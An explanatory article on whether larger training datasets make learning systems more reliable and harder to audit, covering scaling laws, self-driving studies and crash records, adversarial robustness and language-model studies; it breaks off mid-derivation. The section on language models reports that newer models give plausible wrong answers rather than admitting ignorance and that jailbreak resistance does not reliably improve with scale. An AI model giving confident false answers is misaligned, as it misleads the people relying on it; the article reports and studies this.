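# Dataset size, reliability and auditability in learning systems

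## What are reliability and auditability, and why does dataset size matter to both?

A learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Self-driving cars, software that reads medical scans, image classifiers and language models (programs that predict and produce text) all depend on such systems. Dataset size is the number of examples used for training, measured in images, documents, hours, miles or tokens (the short pieces into which software splits text). Developers have moved to larger datasets because a system's average error usually falls as the number of examples grows.

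Reliability is how consistently a system performs correctly in use, including under uncommon conditions. Auditability is how far someone other than the developer can establish what went into training and check the developer's claims. A larger dataset may make a system more reliable because it holds more examples of uncommon conditions, but it may also make the system harder to audit because nobody can read billions of items. Researchers and safety engineers disagree about whether the gain in reliability is large enough to make a system safe.

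### Learning by average error

Training relies on a loss function, a formula that turns a model's mistakes on the training examples into a number. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings, called parameters, to make that number small. For a car's camera, the loss may cover missed objects, misclassified objects and errors of position. The algorithm rarely gets the loss down to zero, and even a loss of zero on the training data would not guarantee correct answers on images the camera captures later.

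What the algorithm lowers is normally an average in which every example counts the same. Suppose that a car's image classifier faces a million scenes, of which 1,000 show something rare, such as a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road. The developers then replace it with a better model:

| | Errors in 999,000 ordinary scenes | Errors in 1,000 rare scenes | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
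| First model | 49,950 (5%) | 800 (80%) | 5.08% |
| Second model | 9,990 (1%) | 800 (80%) | 1.08% |

The average error has fallen by almost four fifths, but the second model fails on the person with the bicycle exactly as often as the first. Training puts little pressure on the model to correct this. Removing all 800 rare errors from the first model would lower the average by 0.08 of a percentage point. Reducing the error on ordinary scenes from 5 percent to 4.9 percent would lower it by more, because that would remove 999 errors. This example is simplified, because more training data usually contains more rare scenes too, and the error on them may also fall, though often much more slowly.

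An average of this kind also ignores how much harm each error does. It counts braking for a plastic bag and failing to brake for a pedestrian as one error each. The National Academies committee defines safety risk by both the frequency and the severity of harm, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. In 2018 an Uber car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road at night. American transport accident investigators, cited by the National Academies, found that the vision system switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, says more generally that a model's mean performance can improve smoothly while it still fails catastrophically on rare cases.

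### Data, model and behaviour

Checking a learning system can mean inspecting its data, understanding the model or testing its behaviour. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Inspecting the data means checking where the examples came from, whether their labels are right, and how many show a person with a bicycle at night. Someone with complete access to the data would still not know what the model had learned from it.

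Interpretability is how far people can understand what a trained model computes and why it gave a particular output. The National Academies committee finds it easy to see that a neural network extracts informative features from images, but difficult to determine how it delimits those features. An engineer therefore cannot inspect the model to find the situations that its training missed.

Testing the behaviour means running the system and counting failures. The tester doesn't need the data or any insight into the model, but learns only how the system behaves under the conditions tested. In an open-loop test, the tester compares the system's outputs with a recording, so a bad steering decision has no consequences. In a closed-loop test, on a road or in a simulator, the system's actions change what happens next.

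The Tempe crash shows how the three differ. A log of the car's outputs is enough to show that the classification kept changing. An investigator would need the training data to find out whether it included many people walking bicycles in the dark. Neither the log nor the dataset would reveal why the classification kept changing, because the reason lies in the model's internal computation.

### The scaling law

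Researchers describe the effect of more data with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the errors of several training runs. The basic form is

error = floor + constant / data^exponent

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) explains that for language models it corresponds to the entropy of natural text. Most sentences can continue in more than one way, and no model can predict which continuation the writer chose. The constant sets how far above the floor the curve begins.

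The exponent determines how fast the remaining excess shrinks. Ten times the data divides the excess by 10 to the power of the exponent, so with an exponent of 0.3 the excess halves. A system with a floor of 2 percent and an error of 10 percent after a million examples would then reach 6 percent after ten million, 4 percent after a hundred million and 3 percent after a billion. Each step takes ten times as much data as the one before and reduces the error by half as much. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the excess once takes about a thousand times the data. Exponents in language-model experiments are often small, according to Zhao, and *Fast and Simplex* cites studies in which most new techniques shift the curve without changing its exponent.

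Scaling laws summarise experiments, and they can stop holding. Zhao warns that a small mistake in the estimated floor distorts the exponent, and that a fitted line can stay accurate over several orders of magnitude and then fail when a new bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of good data. He recommends testing a fitted law against a larger run that was not used in the fit. The error in the formula is again an average, so a developer who knows the curve perfectly still learns nothing from it about the 1,000 rare scenes.

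### Scale can mean data, model or computing power

A finding that "scale" helps need not be a finding about data. The computing power that training takes grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples, so developers with a bigger budget usually enlarge the model and the dataset together. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds a condition to the scaling law: error tends to follow a power law in data, parameters or computing power only while the other two are not bottlenecks. A common extended formula has a separate term for each of the two ingredients:

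L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, L∞ is its floor, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are fitted constants. If N is too small, the middle term dominates and extra data barely reduces the loss, just as extra parameters barely reduce it if D is too small.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models at the self-driving company Waymo to predict how road users will move and to plan the car's own path. Performance improved as a power law of total computing power. But in the best allocation, model size grew one and a half times as fast as dataset size, so the improvement cannot be credited to data alone.

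To isolate the effect of data, a researcher has to hold something else constant. One way is to fix the number of parameters and vary only the dataset size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) writes the resulting loss as L(D) with a subscript N. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) instead held computing power constant. They compared training a model on one pass through 100 billion image-text pairs with training the same model on ten passes through 10 billion. When the task was to identify the part of the world where a photograph of household life was taken, accuracy was 41.7 percent with the larger dataset and 35.9 percent with the smaller one. Since the model and computing power were the same, the difference comes from training on new examples rather than repeated ones.

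### How large datasets are

ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which researchers tested the first successful deep networks for vision, holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to figures from the project's website reproduced by the University of Central Florida. The portion used for its competition has 1,281,167 training images, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Web-scale collections are hundreds of times larger. Wang and colleagues report that LAION-5B, a public dataset of images with accompanying text, has 5 billion pairs and that their own private dataset has 100 billion. For language, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The Waymo dataset of Baniodeh and colleagues covers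 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers.

A person inspecting one image per second, without sleep, would need five and a half months to get through ImageNet and about 158 years for LAION-5B. Watching the Waymo recordings would take 51 years. Reading the DeepSeek corpus at five tokens per second, a normal reading speed, would take some 200,000 years.

Reported dataset sizes can mislead because they depend on the unit being counted. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another language model, describes a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other tokenisers (programs that split text into tokens) in its comparison. Waymo's researchers obtained 541 million training examples from 59.8 million half-minute recordings by sliding a 16-second window along each recording in steps of 1.5 seconds.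 Neighbouring examples therefore share most of their content, so there are far fewer separate situations than examples.

An outsider also learns little about a dataset's contents from its size. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out that DeepSeek's paper names no specific datasets or licence sources, and DeepSeek's model card divides the material into two broad categories, public and licensed. About 70 percent of Motif 3's corpus comes from Nemotron data releases, which its developers list by name. An outsider who wants to audit the data has a place to start with Motif 3 and almost none with DeepSeek-V4, although the two corpora differ in size by less than a factor of three. Openness tends to expose problems. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of old Polish texts, cites audits of published corpora in which outsiders keep finding problems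 the builders did not report.

### 95 percent and one in a billion

George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the National Academies committee. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports his view that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent performance, while engineers would like safety-critical systems to have an error rate of 10^-9, or one in a billion. That is 50 million times lower than the 5 percent error rate of a system with 95 percent performance. For comparison, deep learning cut the error on ImageNet from 26 percent to under 3 percent, a factor of about nine. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, says the gap exists because machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case.

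The comparison is rough because the 5 percent is an error rate per image, whereas engineers usually state failure rates per hour of operation. One misread image also need not cause a crash, because the camera takes another a fraction of a second later. Repeated images help less than they would if errors were independent, in which case seven misreadings in a row at 5 percent each would be rarer than one in a billion. Whatever makes an object hard to recognise in one image is usually still there in the next, as it was in Tempe. The National Academies committee considers the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone" and wants engineers to assume that the learned parts will err and design the surrounding system accordingly.

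### The dispute

People who see more data as the route to safety can point to a long record of predictable improvement, which now extends beyond average error on recordings. Baniodeh and colleagues found that their driving models also did better in closed-loop simulation as they scaled up. At equal computing power, the best driving model was about fifty times smaller than the best language model. They suspect this is partly because driving models need more data to capture less common kinds of driving, which would be a reason to collect more. Wang and colleagues saw little gain on common Western-centred tests when they increased the data from 10 to 100 billion examples, but clear gains in the long tail, the many conditions that are individually rare but together make up a large share of cases. Telugu, which accounts for less than 0.04 percent of the web, benefited a great deal. On this view,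 how rare a situation is depends partly on how much data one has collected. A situation that arises once in a million miles would occur five or six times in Waymo's 5.6 million miles and more than fifty times in a dataset ten times as large. A small dataset that experts chose by hand would contain only the situations they had thought of.

The opposing view is that more data helps but isn't enough on its own. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the performance of a model that imitates recorded driving levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. Medical systems lose accuracy when a hospital uses a different make of scanner, and the National Academies committee notes that this happens even when developers have large, high-quality datasets. A model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and the committee adds that coverage is hard to define,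 particularly when the data was collected for another purpose. Larger datasets make coverage harder to check. An engineer can write down the conditions a small, purpose-built dataset is meant to cover, but the range of a model trained on much of the internet is defined only implicitly, by whatever the dataset happened to contain. Dietterich recommends that developers deliberately gather data to cover the environment in which the system will work, detect situations that are new to it, and then collect more data, retrain and test again. Frueh reports that he also calls for redundancy and a reliable fallback for when the learned component is wrong.

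## Does more training data make a system more reliable?

More data usually lowers a system's average error on recordings. It is harder to establish whether more data also makes the system fail less often in use, partly because few experiments vary only the amount of data. The most direct evidence comes from driving, where researchers have tested the same models on recordings and in simulators.

### Three driving studies

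Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, varied the amount of training data and kept the model's design fixed. Their model learns to plan a car's path from camera images and laser scans by imitating human drivers. They trained it on six datasets, ranging from 10,000 short driving demonstrations to 4 million (about 30,000 hours). Each run continued until the model stopped improving, so the amount of computation also rose, and the largest run took about fifty times as many training steps as the smallest.

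In the open-loop test, the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's fell as training data increased, following a power law with an exponent of 0.188. Ten times the data cut the error by 35 percent. For the closed-loop test, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 recorded scenes as three-dimensional simulations and let the model drive. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first but more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The researchers suspect that once the model follows the human path closely, the small deviations that remain rarely affect safety, so further gains depend more on which situations the data contains.

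Another of their results suggests that more data helps. They removed two kinds of scene from the training data, one of them steering around an obstacle on a highway, and then ran the open-loop test on those scenes. A model trained on 50,000 demonstrations did worse on them than on similar scenes it had seen in training. With 2 million demonstrations, the gap was much smaller, and the error on the highway scenes was lower than on the familiar ones. The researchers think the model combined high-speed driving with low-speed swerving, which it had learned separately.

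*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study done largely at the chip company NVIDIA, examined how much more data a developer needs for a given improvement. The researchers trained models of two sizes on between 16 and 8,192 hours of data. For the smaller model, they estimated that cutting the error at the end of a three-second path by 1 percent would take about 4,000 additional hours. A 3 percent cut would take 29,000 hours and a 5 percent cut 273,000, which is 33 times all the data they had. These estimates may be too low, because when the researchers fitted their formula to runs of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would achieve an error that actually took 8,192.

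The amount of data needed rises so steeply because the model's error is already close to the fitted floor. According to the formula, about 93 percent of the error at 8,192 hours would remain even with unlimited data, so more data alone could never reduce this model's error by 7 percent. A larger model, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, could improve by that much, and it reached the same error with about 3,000 hours.

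In the closed-loop test, Naumann and colleagues measured how far the car drove before leaving the drivable area in two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic. The distance grew with the dataset up to 256 hours and then levelled off at around one kilometre, although the error on recordings kept falling. Enlarging the part of the model that plans the path did not help. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to a distribution shift that the model itself causes. Recordings mostly show human drivers near the middle of the lane. The model's small errors move the car towards the edge, where the model has few examples of how to recover, and more recordings of good driving add few such examples.

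Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo varied model size, data and computing power together. They trained 84 models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of computing power, then adapted them to drive in 30-second simulated scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell roughly as a power law of computing power. Because the count includes both collisions and excessive caution, it does not show how fast collisions alone declined.

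| Study | What varied | Largest dataset | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Data, with more training steps for larger datasets | About 30,000 hours | Safety gains slowed |
| Naumann and colleagues | Data, with two model sizes | 8,192 hours | No gain after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Model size, data and computing power together | 447,000 hours | Failures kept falling |

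### What could reconcile the driving results

Earlier researchers found that success on recordings did not carry over to simulated driving. To explain this, Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those researchers compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective, any of which could have disrupted the relationship. This explanation cannot account for the results of Zheng or Naumann, who each compared versions of a single design.

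A more promising explanation is the difference in the models' inputs. Waymo's model gets a processed description of the scene, with the positions and speeds of road users, the lane lines and the state of the traffic lights. The models of Zheng and Naumann use raw sensor data, so in a simulator they rely on artificial images that differ from the real ones they were trained on. This mismatch may explain part of their plateau, although Naumann and colleagues saw no benefit when they altered their training images to reduce the mismatch. The Waymo result is also limited by its inputs, because a test that gives the planner a list of pedestrians cannot reveal a failure to recognise one, such as the failure in Tempe.

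The driving method also differed. Ten times a second, Waymo's model generated 128 candidate paths and chose one close to the others, with a bonus for progress. This tends to discard unusual choices before they can accumulate. Two quiet highway scenarios may also be weak evidence about city driving, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their closed-loop scenes did not match their open-loop ones.

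Together, the studies suggest that more data improves actual driving until something else limits it, such as model size or a lack of recovery examples. The choice of data also matters. Zheng and colleagues added about 17,000 examples of one weak scenario while keeping the total constant, and cut the error in that scenario by a third. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to keep Waymo's model and simulator fixed and vary only the dataset.

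### Musk's 10 billion miles

In January 2026 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data. According to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*, his reason was that reality has a "super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) explains that the remark was about NVIDIA's plans to enter the business and implied that NVIDIA was years behind.

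Tesla passed that number within months, at least by one count. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers and brakes customers' cars while the driver watches. Carscoops reported 10.03 billion miles driven with FSD, more than 3.7 billion of them in cities, but judged that an unsupervised version still did not appear close. By late April the fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

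However, the FSD mile counter does not measure the amount of training data. It includes every mile driven with the system on, whether or not Tesla trains on the recording, and excludes miles that people drove themselves, which a system can also learn from.

Musk said that 10 billion miles were needed, not that they would be enough. If he had claimed they were enough, Tesla's supervised fleet would be evidence against him, since passing that total did not make customers' cars driverless. Waymo is the obvious counterexample to the claim that so many miles are needed. It runs more than 2,000 driverless vehicles in several American cities and has driven more than 127 million miles without a driver, a distance Tesla's fleet covers in under five days. Someone defending Musk could reply that Waymo also learns from test drives and simulation, or that a car without Waymo's sensors and maps needs more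 examples.

The scaling studies give no reason to expect a threshold at 10 billion miles or anywhere else. On a power law with Zheng's exponent, each tenfold increase in miles reduces the error by 35 percent, whether from 100 million to 1 billion or from 1 billion to 10 billion. A developer can choose an acceptable error rate and calculate the data needed to reach it, but the result depends on the model and on how closely the error continues to follow the power law.

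### Crash records of Tesla and Waymo

Companies that test or operate automated vehicles in the United States report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Jacobs' *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* reports nine crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, between July and November 2025. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* extends the count to mid-January 2026 and compares it with Waymo's. Tesla's mileage is an estimate by the news site Electrek.

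| | Miles driven | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis, July to November 2025 | About 500,000 | 9 | 55,000 |
| Tesla robotaxis, to mid-January 2026 | About 800,000 | 14 | 57,000 |
| Waymo, without a driver | More than 127 million | About 1,300, from the rate | 98,000 |
| Average American driver, minor crashes, according to Tesla | | | 229,000 |
| Average American driver, crashes reported to police | | | About 500,000 |

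Tesla has far more recorded driving than Waymo, but on these figures it crashed 1.7 times as often. However, Tesla's rate is based on only 14 crashes. If crashes are independent random events, its true rate could be anywhere from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, a range that includes Waymo's rate.

Tesla's later record is harder to turn into a crash rate. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company's AI chief claimed in July 2026 more than 380,000 miles without supervision and "zero notable incidents". By Tesla's own figure, an average human driver would have had one or two minor crashes over that distance, and it is unclear whether those would count as notable. Tesla then launched a driverless service with a new vehicle, the Cybercab. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*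 (Loynds, 2026) says the vehicle had eight crashes in its first two months. Four of them happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver on board.

Cars with FSD and Tesla's other driver-assistance features provide a much larger sample. In the analyst's newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counts crashes in which airbags deployed. Between January and September 2026, there were 414 such crashes off highways, up 186 percent from the year before, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent. Motorhead concludes that crashes grew faster than miles driven, in a period when Tesla was collecting data faster than before. City driving, which is harder, also rose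 from 36 to 42 percent of total miles. That may explain part of the decline in safety, but it doesn't obviously explain the rise in highway crashes.

Several differences between Tesla and Waymo prevent anyone from attributing their records to data:

- **Sensors and maps.** Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and laser scanners and use detailed maps made in advance. Tesla relies on cameras and does not depend on such maps.
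- **Service area.** Fewer than 50 Tesla robotaxis were working in a limited part of Austin when Waymo had over 2,000 vehicles in several cities.
- **Human supervision.** Tesla's cars in the 2025 figures carried a safety monitor who could intervene, which should have reduced crashes. People also caused some: Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a remote operator who drove a car up a kerb into a metal fence and another who hit a construction barricade.
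- **Crash reporting.** The robotaxi filings include contacts that a human driver might never report, such as a bus collision in which the Tesla was stationary. Tesla long withheld the descriptions of its crashes as confidential, and it changed one report from property damage to an injury with hospitalisation five months later.

Records of serious crashes have gaps too. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further deaths in NHTSA filings but found that redactions limited what the public could learn about them.

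### Images: attacks and unfamiliar conditions

Research on images separates two kinds of reliability that a road test mixes together: resistance to deliberate attack and accuracy under a distribution shift. An attacker can make a classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that resisting such changes can take much more data than classifying unaltered images accurately.

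The proof uses an artificial problem with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers. One class has a fixed pattern, the other has the same pattern with all signs reversed, and random noise is added to both. A typical number in the pattern has size 1, while the noise can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). The noise may be much larger than any single number in the pattern, but a classifier that combines the evidence from all d numbers can average it out. One training example is then enough to classify new examples with high accuracy.

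An attacker who can shift every number by a small amount ε can choose all d shifts to push the classifier's total the wrong way. The damage equals ε times the sum of the sizes of the classifier's weights. After a single training example, those weights are largely noise, so their sum is of the order of d × d^(1/4). The evidence for the correct class is only of the order of d, so the attacker wins when d is large. Averaging n training examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the number of examples needed to bring the damage below the evidence grows in proportion to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, whatever model it uses. For a small colour photograph of 3,072 numbers, √d is about 55.

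The extra data is not always necessary. In another artificial problem, where every number is either +1 or −1, a classifier can undo the attack by rounding each input. Real images fall between these two cases. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best classifiers of the time withstood attacks on nearly all their training images but fewer than half of the test images.

Later researchers found easier ways to get much of the missing data. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) added 500,000 images without human labels and improved resistance considerably. Others used artificially generated images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) varied model size, dataset size and the quality of the generated images. Its best model correctly classified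 74 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and its fitted curves level off near 90 percent. People also seem to level off near 90 percent, because some attacks change an image so much that it no longer shows the original object. Scale helps, but the researchers consider it impractical to close most of the remaining gap that way.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, is the important early case for distribution shift. Earlier classifiers trained on ImageNet lost much of their accuracy when tested on sketches or objects in odd positions, but CLIP lost far less. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP's robustness came from the size of its dataset, the dataset's diversity, the use of captions in training or testing, or the training objective. To isolate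 the effect of captions, they recovered the original text for part of ImageNet and used CLIP's method to train a model on those images and their text. The model was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier of similar accuracy. They concluded that the diversity of the training images explained most of CLIP's advantage and that the other factors contributed little.

Diverse training data might help because the model learns something general, or because the data already includes the supposedly unfamiliar conditions. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing drawings, paintings and other renditions from a large web dataset. CLIP models trained on the remaining natural photographs did much worse on renditions, so a significant part of the apparent robustness to new styles had come from seeing those styles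 in training.

The gain is still useful, because a system that has learned from sketches will handle sketches. The gains for Telugu that Wang and colleagues found with 100 billion examples are similar. But a larger dataset helps to the extent that it covers the conditions of use, so a billion more daytime photographs may do little for a camera used at night.

### Language models: fewer errors, different errors

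*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks including addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. Model size, data, computing power and tuning with human feedback all varied, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data. The newer models gave more correct answers overall, but they still failed on some questions that people find easy, so users could not identify a level of difficulty at which it was safe to trust them. The newer models also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

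The newest of those models date from 2023. The last of these findings may also have more to do with incentives than with scale. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that common tests reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. Developers could change this incentive without changing the amount of data.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) claims that larger models are less reliable in another respect. He compared existing models of different sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, across three families. The models wrote long factual answers, and another language model with web search checked each claim. Chakrabarti measured the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer, which he calls the knowledge gap, and the relative increase in that share by the end, which he calls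 degradation. As model size increased, the knowledge gap shrank by a factor of up to 7.0, while degradation grew by a factor of up to 39.

Both figures come from biographies written by Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The last column here follows from the two before it:

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97.0% | 1.6% (not significant) | 99% |
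| 1.7 billion | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95% |
| 4 billion | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92% |
| 8 billion | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69% |
| 14 billion | 15.8% | 127.2% | 36% |
| 32 billion | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45% |

Much of the 39-fold growth arises because Chakrabarti measures degradation relative to the starting error rate. A model that is wrong 90 percent of the time at the start can get at most 11 percent worse, whereas one that starts at 14 percent can get several times worse. In percentage points, the error rate rose over an answer by about 5 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 32 for the 32-billion-parameter model, a sixfold difference. This increase shows no steady trend between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. The largest model is still right more often at the end of its answer than the small ones are at the beginning. In the OLMo family, the larger model degraded less on the same biographies, though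 the uncertainty is wide. The paper's summary opens with "Bigger language models are less reliable", which is therefore misleading if reliability means how often a claim is correct.

Chakrabarti has stronger evidence that one error makes later errors more likely. A language model writes one token at a time, basing each on what it has already written, so after a false statement it tends to continue in a way that fits. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the smallest Qwen3 model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71, although its absolute risk after an unsupported claim was lower, at 50 percent compared with 80 percent for the smallest model. When he used a larger model to steer the choice of tokens after the first error, unsupported claims in the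 rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent. This method requires a stronger model, and he tested all the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to systems that check their work.

### A theoretical ceiling

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some tasks cap reliability however large the model or dataset. He writes X for the input and Y for the desired output, and defines the ceiling as

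R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. Suppose there are eight equally likely answers, or three bits of uncertainty, and a question narrows them to two. The question removes two of the three bits, so the ceiling, R*, is two thirds. A model can process the information in the question but cannot add information about which of the two remaining answers the user wants. R* is a share of information rather than a percentage of correct answers, since a model guessing between the two would be right half the time.

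Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that more context could remove and a part that reflects taste. Looking up a document or asking a follow-up question can raise the ceiling for a factual question, but the ceiling for a poem always stays below 1 because readers disagree about which poem is best. The ceiling is already 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, so the theory sets no limit below perfect reliability there. The theory's strongest practical implication is that developers should sometimes supply better information at the time of use instead of more training data.

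Longer outputs are also more likely to contain an error. If each token has at least a probability ε of introducing an irreparable error, the probability that an output of L tokens is acceptable is at most e^(−εL). With a risk of one in a thousand per token, at most 37 percent of 1,000-token outputs would be acceptable. This bound depends heavily on the assumption that later tokens cannot repair an earlier error. Majumdar shows that acceptability declines more slowly when a checker catches and corrects mistakes, and that checking works better for program code than for poetry because many coding errors can be detected close to where they occur.

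He also derives a scaling law in which the loss is determined by whichever is scarcer, data or model capacity. Naumann and colleagues found something similar in their work, where a larger model needed 63 percent less data to reach the same error.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Developers often support claims of greater safety with scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether these scores measure anything separate from general ability. They collected many released language models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, and used a statistical method (principal component analysis) to combine them into a single capability score for each model. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. They also compared the benchmarks with the computing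 power used to train each model, but did not vary data or model size themselves.

Scores on many of the benchmarks rose closely with both, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer can therefore report progress on such a benchmark by training a larger model on more data, without doing any work on safety. Ren and colleagues call the practice of presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety "safetywashing".

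A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is more useful, and in some settings safer, even when its benchmark score correlates highly with capability. But with such a high correlation, the benchmark can't show whether a safety technique added anything beyond the effect of scale. In contrast, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, did not improve reliably with capability. Ren and colleagues saw more need for dedicated safety research on measures of this kind, because developers could not count on larger models to improve them.

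## Why do rare conditions need so much more data?

A condition that occurs in a fraction p of examples appears on average once in every 1/p examples. If p is one in a million, a developer needs about a million examples to get one, and a sample of that size has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Getting a hundred examples of the condition would require collecting about a hundred million examples in total.

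Combinations of ordinary circumstances quickly become this rare. Suppose heavy rain, a person pushing a bicycle and a lack of street lighting each occur in one scene in a hundred. If they are independent, all three occur together in one scene in a million. Fatal crashes are rarer still. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that a car as safe as a human driver would travel 100 million miles on average before having one, so even Musk's 10 billion miles would contain only about a hundred. The wait also grows as a system improves, because a safer car gets into fewer dangerous situations it could learn from.

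Waiting time explains why rare examples are scarce. It does not explain why a model may fail to learn from the ones it has.

### The curse of rarity

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that the loss falls. This gradient is the average of the gradients for the individual examples.

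Liu and Feng consider a case in which a model can learn to be safer only from safety-critical events. The updates from ordinary examples average to zero over the long run, but not within any one batch, so they add noise. They compare the usual average of the updates in a batch with one that counts every ordinary example as zero. Both have the same expected value, but the variance of the usual average is at least 1/p times as large, where p is the probability of a safety-critical event. For a one-in-a-million event, the algorithm would need at least a million times as many examples per step to estimate the direction of the update equally well, a problem they call the curse of rarity.

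Liu and Feng write in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), the published version of the article, that the variance could grow "exponentially" with rarity. This growth is less steep than it sounds because they define rarity as the negative logarithm of the event's probability. When an event goes from one in a thousand to one in a million, its rarity doubles from 3 to 6 and the variance grows a thousandfold. That is still a large obstacle. According to Liu and Feng, the usual methods for balancing common and uncommon classes can handle ratios of up to about 1,000, while safety-critical events in driving often exceed a ratio of a million.

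The result depends on the assumption that ordinary examples change the model's parameters about as much as critical ones do. Liu and Feng defend this assumption mainly for the beginning of training, when the parameters are random. Later, ordinary scenes should barely change a model that predicts them correctly, so the noise they add should fade. The curse of rarity would last only if something kept the ordinary examples noisy.

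### Signal and noise

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose such a source of noise in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Many road scenes have several correct answers, and a recording shows only one. Suppose that half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and that the model has learned these odds exactly. Each new recording still pushes the model towards the side its driver chose, so the noise persists however good the model becomes.

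Their derivation follows a single rare condition, which always has the same correct answer, through training on T examples:

1. The condition appears about pT times. Each appearance pushes the model the same way, so the signal grows as pT.
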